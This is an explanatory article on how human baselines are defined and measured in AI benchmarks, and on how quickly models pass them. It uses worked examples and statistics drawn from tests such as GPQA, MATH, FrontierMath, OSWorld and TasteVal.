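# Human baselines in AI evaluation, and how fast models move past them

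## What is a human baseline, and what does passing one mean?

A human baseline is the score or working time that a specified group of people achieves on a set of tasks. Researchers compare it with an AI system's result on the same tasks. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The systems that attract the most attention are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

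A score on its own is hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 62%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems, that would be far above the 35% that 40 strong undergraduates and specialists solved between them in four and a half hours with internet access. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it would be poor, since crowd workers (people paid small sums for online tasks) get 88.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it falls between the 34.5% of crowd workers and the 89.8% that the exam's creators estimated for experts. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, collects these human scores. The score from random guessing also varies by test, and is about 25% on a four-option exam.

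Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. Comparing those scores ranks the models but doesn't show how they compare with people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose instead to place each system by the share of a human sample that it outperforms, with both attempting the same tasks under the same instructions and with the same tools. Benchmarks often lack a human baseline, however. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) of 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text found that 49 reported one. Only one benchmark stated how long its human participants had.

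"Human" also needs a qualifier. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorts baselines into human levels, or tiers:

- Average person: a crowd worker or other participant without special training.
- Skilled generalist: someone with advanced education in a different field from the one tested.
- Domain expert: a PhD-level specialist or experienced professional in the tested field.
- Top performer: an elite individual, such as a Fields Medal mathematician, or the best result on record.
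- Committee: several people from one of these groups, with a majority vote or a team score.

The choice of group can move a baseline by more than fifty points, as MMLU shows.

### The lead and the three intervals

Write s(t) for the best score that any model released by time t has reached, and h for the human baseline. The lead is then

s(t) − h,

which is negative while people are ahead and zero at parity. Taking the best score so far, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does, means that s(t) never falls when a developer releases a smaller or cheaper model. The crossing date is the release date of the first model with s(t) ≥ h.

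Discussions of how fast AI overtakes people tend to conflate three intervals. *Time to parity* runs from the benchmark's publication to the crossing date. The *tier gap* runs from when models cross one human level to when they cross the next, for example from average person to expert. *Time to ceiling* runs from a crossing date to when scores approach the test's maximum.

An invented example shows how they differ. A benchmark comes out in January 2022. The average person scores 40% on it, an expert 70% and the best person 90%. Models then come out as follows, with leads in percentage points.

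| Model release | Score | Best so far, s(t) | Lead over average (40%) | Lead over expert (70%) | Lead over best person (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | 22% | 22% | −18 | −48 | −68 |
| Jan 2023 | 38% | 38% | −2 | −32 | −52 |
| Jul 2023 | 46% | 46% | +6 | −24 | −44 |
| Mar 2024 | 61% | 61% | +21 | −9 | −29 |
| Sep 2024 | 73% | 73% | +33 | +3 | −17 |
| Nov 2024 | 69% | 73% | +33 | +3 | −17 |
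| Mar 2025 | 84% | 84% | +44 | +14 | −6 |
| Jul 2025 | 91% | 91% | +51 | +21 | +1 |
| Jan 2026 | 97% | 97% | +57 | +27 | +7 |
| Jul 2026 | 98% | 98% | +58 | +28 | +8 |

Each crossing date comes from the first row where that lead is zero or more. If "near the maximum" means 95%, models reach the ceiling in January 2026, and these are the intervals in months.

| Human level | Crossing date | Time to parity | Tier gap from the level below | Time to ceiling |
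|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Jul 2023 | 18 | – | 30 |
| Expert | Sep 2024 | 32 | 14 | 16 |
| Best person | Jul 2025 | 42 | 10 | 6 |

Models took 10, 18, 24 or 42 months to pass people on this test, and each figure is correct for a different way of measuring. The climb from average to best human performance took 24 months, while counting only from when models reached expert level gives 10. All four figures describe the same ten releases.

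Each interval also depends on things other than the models. If the same questions had come out in January 2024, time to parity with experts would have been eight months instead of 32, and models would have been ahead of the average person on the day of publication. The tier gaps depend on how far apart the people are. The best score rose by about 1.9 points a month between July 2023 and September 2024 and by 1.8 from then to July 2025, so the second gap is shorter mainly because 20 points separate the best person from the expert, while 30 separate the expert from the average person. Release schedules matter too, because the September 2024 model's developer may have had a system at 70% some months earlier. In June 2024, an observer could have said only that parity with experts would take more than 29 months. Statisticians call a case like this, where only a lower limit is known, a censored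 observation.

Time to ceiling is the least precisely defined of the three, because researchers disagree on where the ceiling begins. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* requires more than 90%. Under the 90% rule, the invented test reaches its ceiling in July 2025, with the same release that passes the best person. Under the 80% rule, it reaches its ceiling in March 2025, four months before any model passes the best person, so the time to ceiling is negative.

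*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest level yet observed. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks show saturation. The definition uses neither a fixed threshold nor a human baseline. Models can reach human level and still differ clearly from one another, so a benchmark can remain useful after models pass its human baseline.

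### Why a bounded score hides the lead

In the invented example, the lead over the average person reaches 58 points, but the lead over the best person reaches only 8 and could never exceed 10, because scores stop at 100%. A model slightly better than the best person might score 97% and a vastly better one 99%, so a graph of those scores would show progress flattening just when models moved furthest from people.

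Benchmarks on the same chart can have very different maximum values, even when scores are expressed as a percentage of the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses this scale, on which 105% means 5% better than people. With a baseline of 90%, the highest possible value is 111%. With FrontierMath's 35% baseline, it is 286%. A line that levels off at 110% may therefore do so only because scores are close to the test's maximum.

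Error rates recover some of the lost detail. A rise from 90% to 99% adds only nine points, but it cuts errors tenfold, from ten in a hundred to one, which is a large change for someone who has to check the work. In the example, the best person gets 10% of the questions wrong. The July 2025 model gets 9% wrong, the January 2026 model 3% and the July 2026 model 2%, so the July 2026 model makes a fifth as many errors as the best person.

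Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. The odds of a score s are s/(1 − s), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s)).

At 90% the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, which is 11 times higher. The same elevenfold increase takes a model from 50% to about 92%, so on a log-odds scale the nine-point gain is as large as the 42-point gain. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so in practice it gives only a lower limit on ability.

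Both measures magnify any flaw in the questions. OSWorld, for example, tests everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The research group Epoch AI reviewed its tasks and judged that about 10% have errors serious enough to invalidate them. A flawless system might therefore score around 90%, though this limit is inexact because some of the errors are lax scoring rules that accept poor work. By August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The remaining 9.8% is not the system's own error rate, because it may include failures caused by flawed tasks.

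Stanford HAI reports a much higher share of invalid questions, 42%, for another test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure probably does not apply to the whole test. The chart behind it plots precision among 50 questions, apparently those that a detection method flagged as most suspicious. Qualified human annotators also score 96.8% on GSM8K, which would be unlikely if 42% of all its questions were invalid.

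Scales without a top, such as chess ratings, avoid the ceiling. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives about 0.91 and an 800-point lead about 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the ratings are log-odds on a different scale, and a machine's rating can keep rising as long as it keeps beating strong opponents. Measuring a machine's lead over people also requires rating people on the same scale. Chess ratings cover both, but the Arena leaderboard, which produces chess-style ratings from users' votes between two models' answers, rates models only against each other.

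A capability index can also avoid the ceiling, by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, harder tests can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to such a scale by entering them as if they were models.

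Cost and speed can keep improving after accuracy stops. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed separately, and note that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. The time people need for a task can also serve as a measure, and it has no built-in maximum.

### Once, beyond doubt, or on every task

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people. By the definition above, GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline by 2.6 points.

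With only 361 tasks, the OpenAI model's lead over the human score could be due to chance. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error of a score s on n questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n). For the OpenAI model this is 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 70.5% to 79.5%, and the human score is well inside it. The human score also has a standard error. If it is treated as one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.3 points, which is larger than the lead. A paired comparison, which compares results task by task, would usually reduce that error, but it needs the human results for each task.

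The human score of 72.4% comes from computer science students who attempted the original 2024 version, but the maintainers changed most of the task instructions in July 2025. Clearer instructions would probably have helped the students too, so their score may be too low a baseline for the revised test.

By August 2026, sampling error no longer put the pass in doubt. Yutori lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, which is a lead of 13.6 points, or more than four standard errors by the same calculation. The pass in March and the secure pass by August are both legitimate crossing dates, so a record of AI progress needs to state which kind it uses.

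Passing on every task is a much stronger condition than either. In the invented example, the September 2024 model scores 73% and the expert 70%. The model misses 27 of every 100 questions, and the expert could have answered all 27 correctly. A model can therefore have a higher total score and still fail at many things that people can do.

The same holds from one test to the next. *OSWorld2.0*, which has longer and messier tasks, appeared in June 2026, three months after models passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified. The best model at the time completed 20.6% of the new tasks. Results are just as uneven across whole skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's follow-up to its first scale, placed frontier models at the end of August 2026 above every human level on scientific knowledge but below experts on abstract puzzles.

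Burnell and colleagues build this distinction into their proposal, which divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They consider a system to have a significant weakness if it falls below the human median on any one faculty, whatever its average. Their most demanding profile is the 99th percentile on all ten. They note that matching the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

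## Whose performance should set the baseline?

A percentile means something only for a stated population, so Burnell and colleagues also have to specify whose scores make up the human distribution. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US). They want a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability. They limit it to adults with this much schooling because they want to know how systems will cope with real-world situations, which require knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

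A representative sample of adults suits broad faculties such as memory and attention, which every adult uses. It works less well for specialist tasks. If one adult in 500 can answer difficult questions in organic chemistry, a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about two such people. A system could outperform 990 of the 1,000, reaching the 99th percentile, while knowing less chemistry than either specialist. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny before concluding anything from a 99th-percentile result.

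*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, argues for using experts as the baseline. Many readers of such tests treat expert performance as the threshold for high competence. On many of these tasks an average adult could do little more than guess, so outperforming one would reveal little about a model's competence. The standard also warns that small groups of experts produce noisy baselines, and asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

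The people counted as experts in a human baseline can differ widely in training. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, used a human group in which 74.4% held doctorates and 7.7% had only a bachelor's degree. The researchers matched each person's field to the subfield of the questions, since a biologist isn't an expert in chemistry. The published percentages are all consistent with a group of 39 people. If that was the group's size, the human baseline for physics came from seven physicists.

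Each kind of group suits a different question:

| Group | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Can the model do what ordinary people do without training? |
| Representative adults | What share of the adult population does the model outperform? |
| Specialists from other fields | Does the task need expertise, or are general ability and a search engine enough? |
| Domain experts | Can the model match the people an employer would hire for this task? |
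| Best single person | Has the model gone beyond the human range? |
| Committee | Can the model match what several people achieve between them? |

Crowd workers can be the right choice even when researchers can afford experts. *GAIN* (2026) gives models everyday workplace situations and has them choose whether to comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision. No profession has special authority over such choices, so the researchers recruited people aged 23 or over with work experience and gave them the same instructions as the models. Seven workers judged each of the 1,200 scenarios, so the results also show where ordinary people disagree.

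### One science test, two expert baselines

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which domain experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the original human results. Experts who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. The 31-point gap shows that time and a search engine don't replace expertise on these questions, which is the reason to include outsiders.

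Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, the test's creators kept questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists the resulting human scores as 81.2% for experts and 21.9% for specialists from other fields.

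Both figures are distorted because they come from the same answers used to select the questions. If at most one in three outsiders answered each question correctly, the outsiders can't score above 33.3% on the subset, whatever they know. The selection rule is probably why they scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Keeping only questions that experts answered correctly inflates those experts' scores. If all the questions were equally hard and every expert had a 65% chance of answering each one correctly, two experts would both be right on about 42% of them (0.65 × 0.65). On that subset, the two experts would score 100%, while a third would still score 65%. The 35-point difference would be due to luck. Real questions vary in difficulty and clarity, so selection also removes some bad ones, and a new expert should do somewhat better on the subset than on the full set. If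 the rule had been applied strictly, the original experts would have scored 100%. They scored 81.2%, which implies that some questions were kept despite an expert's wrong answer, perhaps because the expert later recognised the mistake.

OpenAI recruited its own PhD-level experts to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. These experts had no part in selecting the questions, so selection did not inflate their score. It is 4.7 points above the original experts' score on the full set and 11.5 points below their score on Diamond. This suggests less than a third of the original experts' 16-point gain came from better or easier questions, and the rest from reusing the same answers. The split is rough because OpenAI's experts may have been stronger or weaker than the original ones, but 69.7% is still the better estimate of what a new expert would score.

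| Baseline on GPQA Diamond | Human score | First model above it | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists from other fields | 21.9% | GPT-3.5 or earlier | Before the test existed |
| PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% | o1-preview, 73.3% | 12 September 2024 |
| Original expert validators | 81.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, 83% | 25 March 2025 |

The score for o1-preview comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and the score and date for Google's Gemini model come from AI Stats, a site that aggregates benchmark results. Models matched experts about 10 months after GPQA's publication in November 2023 if the lower baseline is used, and about 16 months after if the higher one is used. OpenAI said the earlier result did not mean that o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was more proficient at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

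The leads in the table, 3.6 points for o1-preview and 1.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are too small to make either crossing certain. With 198 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is about three points, and Epoch AI gives a similar figure, 2–3%, for its own GPQA runs. Vals AI measured the same Gemini model at 80.8%, just below the higher baseline. In Vals AI's results, the first model to pass that baseline was OpenAI's o3, with 84.1% in April 2025, and the first to lead it by more than two standard errors was xAI's Grok 4, with 88.1% in July 2025.

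Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives a third expert figure. It describes Diamond as the 198 questions on which PhD experts achieve 65%, but that score is for the full set. The error doesn't change when models passed the expert baseline, because GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 50.6% and o1-preview passed both 65% and 69.7%.

Models now score far above all these baselines. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists an Epoch AI run from October 2026 in which Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4%. Either score means about seven wrong answers out of 198, compared with about 60 for OpenAI's experts and 37 for the original ones. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Models are ahead today whichever expert baseline is used, but the choice changes the date when they passed it by half a year.

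### Baselines from a handful of people

At least GPQA's figures come from a real group of experts. Some equally famous baselines have much less behind them.

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The human scores usually quoted for it are 40% for a computer science doctoral student and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both come from a small exercise that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Six university students each had one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems, doing all calculations by hand. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right. The doctoral student, who didn't especially like mathematics, had the lowest score. The medallist tied for the highest with another experienced competitor and lost both marks to arithmetic slips.

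The six students averaged 72%, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection uses only the lowest and highest scores. It also uses them as baselines for the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, although the students' problems came from the whole test set. With 20 problems, the doctoral student's 40% has a standard error of 11 points, so another draw of problems could easily have produced 30% or 50%. Time limits also matter, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that experts could in theory reach 100% given enough time.

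In OpenAI's figures from September 2024, whether GPT-4o and o1-preview beat the human baseline on MATH depends on which student sets it. GPT-4o scored 60.3%, above the doctoral student but below the average of the six students, and o1-preview scored 85.5%, above the average but below the medallist. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, higher than all six. In 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching even 40% by scale alone would take a model with about 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and expected that new algorithms would be necessary.

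No experts sat MMLU's 57-subject test to produce its expert baseline of 89.8%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, estimated it from the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams that supplied some of the questions, such as about 87% on US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess". They did test crowd workers, who scored 34.5%, about what they would get if they knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest at random.

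The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab classes the 89.8% human baseline on MMLU as a domain-expert score, but no individual is at the 95th percentile in law, medicine, physics and more than 50 other subjects. The figure is closer to the score of a committee with a strong candidate for every subject. It is also too rough an estimate to settle close comparisons, such as those in OpenAI's 2024 figures, where GPT-4o is 1.8 points below it and o1-preview is 2.5 points above. GPT-3 had already passed the crowd-worker baseline when the test was introduced, scoring 43.9% in the original paper.

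Ordinary people set a much higher standard on SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 trick questions and puzzles about space, time and social situations that should be easy without specialist knowledge. Nine people averaged 83.7%, a baseline that Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* calls provisional. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a web page on the test's results.

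The SimpleBench site lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, just below the human average of 83.7%. By 8 September 2026, Tabbit had recorded Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%. If one of the nine human participants had missed five more questions, the human average would have been 81.5%, and the earlier model would have passed it. Even if all 225 human answers were independent, the newer model's 2.9-point lead would be smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.4 points. Larger studies are possible. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants.

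### Individuals, teams and pooled answers

Researchers can combine the same people's answers in several ways, and the baseline can change more with the method than with the people. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, the average individual scores 80%. The group scores 94% if at least three members must be right, and 99.97% if the answers are pooled, meaning that one correct answer is enough. On harder questions, where each person has a 30% chance, the majority rule lowers the score to 16% and pooling raises it to 83%. Pooling always helps because nobody has to recognise which answer is correct, but a majority vote helps only when most people would have been right anyway.

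People working as a team can share knowledge and catch each other's mistakes, but they have to agree on one answer. Epoch AI measured teams directly in a competition at MIT that provided the human baseline for FrontierMath. The benchmark's main set has 300 problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. About forty participants worked in eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could write code and search the web, but not consult AI tools or anyone outside the team.

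The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five, or 22%. Together, the teams solved eight different problems, which makes the pooled human score about 35%. The model therefore beat the average team by less than one problem and fell three short of the pooled score. All five problems it solved were among the eight that the teams solved.

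Epoch AI considers the average team's score too low a baseline and the pooled score too high. The advanced problems covered four fields, and no team had specialists in all four, so a well-staffed team would probably have done better than 19%. Under the pooled score, people had up to eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI estimates human performance on these 23 problems at between 20% and 30%.

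Epoch AI then adjusted the scores for difficulty, because research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark. It calculated a score for each difficulty tier and weighted the tiers as in the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, but the model scored only 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore doubted the method, and suggested that the easier problems in the competition may have been easier than others in their tiers.

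The adjustment also depends heavily on a few problems. Only seven of the 23 came from the two easier tiers, which make up 60% of the full benchmark. Three of those seven were graduate-level problems representing 40% of the benchmark, so solving one more of them would raise the adjusted score by 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for one more research-level problem. Epoch AI ultimately estimated a human baseline of 30% to 50% on the full benchmark and expected models to clearly exceed it by the end of 2025.

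People might have scored higher with more time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. But Epoch AI picked problems that needed less background or fitted the participants' specialisms, which favoured people over a model with much broader knowledge.

Pooling raises model scores too. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a separate set of 48 even harder problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs, but not the same six, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports scores of 13% for one run and 17% for the two together. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 problems in one run, or 31%, while all model runs up to then had together solved 17, or 35%. Pooling added much less in these cases than for the eight human teams, whose score rose from 19% to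 35%. It adds most when participants can solve different problems, as teams with different specialists can. A fair comparison would pool both sides over the same number of attempts or pool neither.

By mid-2026 these choices no longer affected the outcome. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on a revised Tier 4. Its score on Tiers 1 to 3 is 35 points above even the adjusted pooled human score. Tier 4 has no comparable human score because the competition used problems only from the first three tiers. On 12 September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem. That brought the pooled score of all models to 100%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

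Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces Epoch AI's next test, which gives AI systems a fixed budget to prove or disprove 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were still unsolved in August 2026, so there is no human score to pass. The comparison group is in effect everyone who has ever worked on these problems, and their pooled score was zero at the start of the test.

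## How is a human baseline measured, and how far can it be trusted?

Two research teams can recruit people from the same group, give them the same questions and still get very different baselines. Each team has to decide which tasks people attempt, whom to screen out, how long people may prepare, what they earn, how much time and which tools they get, who grades their work, and how to combine many attempts into one score. Most ways of saving money on these steps lower the human score, which makes the models look better by comparison.

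### Tasks, people and preparation

Human time is expensive, so researchers often have people attempt only part of a benchmark. A random sample of questions favours neither people nor models, but using fewer questions makes the results less certain. Choosing questions to suit the human specialists, as Epoch AI partly did for its FrontierMath competition, gives people an advantage.

Borrowing a baseline from an older study can favour the models. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes nearly all its human figures from published work. In one visual-recognition task, its images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People taking the new version would therefore probably beat the old baseline, so the agents' results look better than they should.

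The next step is to recruit people and screen out those who don't try. Suppose nine in ten participants try and average 80% on a four-option test, while the rest click at random and average 25%. The human average drops to 74.5%, and a model at 77% appears to have passed people. But if researchers drop everyone with a low score, they also lose honest participants who found the test hard, and the baseline ends up too high. Checks that don't depend on the test itself are safer. In *HumanVQA*, 84 of 100 online participants passed all eight attention checks, and nobody in the final group failed more than two.

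A model's training usually includes textbooks, research papers and many tests in a similar format, while a human baseliner may first see the format when the timed test begins. Unless baseliners get paid reading time or practice tasks, part of the difference in scores reflects the model's greater familiarity with the material and format.

Low pay and short time limits also favour the models. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, researchers recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers for sessions of up to about five hours. They paid $70 to those whose answers passed the quality checks. For someone who used all the time, that is about $14 an hour, which may be too little to get an engineer's best work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that weak incentives or too little time make the baseline too low, so a model can look more dangerous than it is.

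### The same test for both sides

People and models should get the same information, and *HumanVQA* provides a measure of how much this matters. Its 153 participants answered questions about images from ten benchmarks. The researchers varied how long people saw each image and whether they read the question first. The online participants had these scores, with two answer options per question:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
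|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then the image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| Image for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| Question, then the image for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people in the first viewing condition and only six did in the last, which is the fairest comparison because it is closest to how researchers usually test models. On one of the ten benchmarks, the viewing condition alone changed human accuracy by 24 points.

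Even that condition can lower people's scores. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large images, and its published human score is 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions, where guessing would have given 50%. They viewed the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see. A model that scored 80% would be far below the published baseline but far above the one from *HumanVQA*.

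Graders can also bias the result. *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same criteria and graders for all the outputs under comparison. A shared grader can still be biased. STREAM cites evidence that language models used as graders recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. This would favour a model over a person unless the grader can't tell which of them wrote the answer.

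### Average people and best attempts

Suppose a person and a model are equally good, with normally distributed scores that average 50 points and have a standard deviation of 10 from one attempt to the next. If the model gets five attempts and only the best counts, its best score will average about 62, so it will appear to lead a person who gets one attempt by about 12 points. Taking the best of two attempts adds about 0.56 standard deviations to the average, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16.

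Comparing the best of several experts with a model's average run favours the experts. A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of tries, whether researchers pool the answers or pick the best one. In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to document how they combine the tries.

### The arithmetic of uncertainty

A human baseline is an estimate from a sample of people. Suppose 12 people average 37% on a test, and assume that their individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the mean is

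25 / √12 ≈ 7.2 points,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 51%. A model at 45% is eight points above the measured baseline, but another 12 people from the same group could easily average more than 45%. Halving the standard error would take 48 people, and reducing it to 2.5 points would take 100.

This calculation treats the tasks as fixed. If they stand for a wider range of questions, as in Miller's method, they are a sample too, and NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the two cases. If the 12 people all attempt the same 20 tasks, and the tasks' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error becomes

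√(25²/12 + 30²/20) ≈ 9.9 points.

Recruiting a thousand people would remove almost all the error from sampling people, but the standard error would still be 6.7 points because there are only 20 tasks. A paired comparison with a model on the same tasks would remove some of this remaining error, since tasks that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

Real data rarely fit such a simple formula, so researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of people from the original participants, allowing repeats, and do the same with the tasks. They then recalculate the result, and go through the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) uses this method with 10,000 draws, resampling participants and scenes independently. Resampling only the participants or only the tasks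 would leave out the uncertainty that comes from having sampled the other.

Running a model several times doesn't measure how much the result depends on which people were sampled. *HugAgent* (2025), which tests whether models can predict how individual people reason, therefore also reports intervals computed by resampling its 54 participants. On one task, the highest upper limit for any model was 72.7, below the lower limit of 80.9 for people. On the other task, the intervals overlapped, and the researchers did not claim a difference.

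### TasteVal: 24 researchers and 20 models

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) spent far more on each baseliner than most studies do. To measure how well people and models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, they wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting.

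People and models described experiments in words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code, ran it and reported the results. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell it whether a request came from a person or a model. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one GPU (a chip for training AI models) and 120 hours overall. People could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

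At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model had six attempts per task, and all six counted. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed,

where both reach the same score, the lower of their two final scores. If the expert's final score after 40 hours is one that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. A second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores speed and compares final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

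| System | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

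Four models in the table have compute multipliers above the expert baseline, but only the interval for Opus 5.5 lies entirely above 1. That model's final scores were just 14% higher than the experts'. The two measures can differ this much because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can save many hours. The compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, while the performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

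Some features of the study favour people. People made 24 attempts at eight tasks, and the baseline takes the best attempt at each task, which is the best of three on average, while the models' scores are averages. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn think the models might do better if they had the same budget.

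Other features favour the models. People had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automated monitor rejected about 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the descriptions lacked necessary details. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten, so practice helped. Rejections used no GPU time, though, and probably frustrated people more than they lowered their scores.

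The tasks also provided a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld this score from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, the experts it was compared with had seen their scores, and with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

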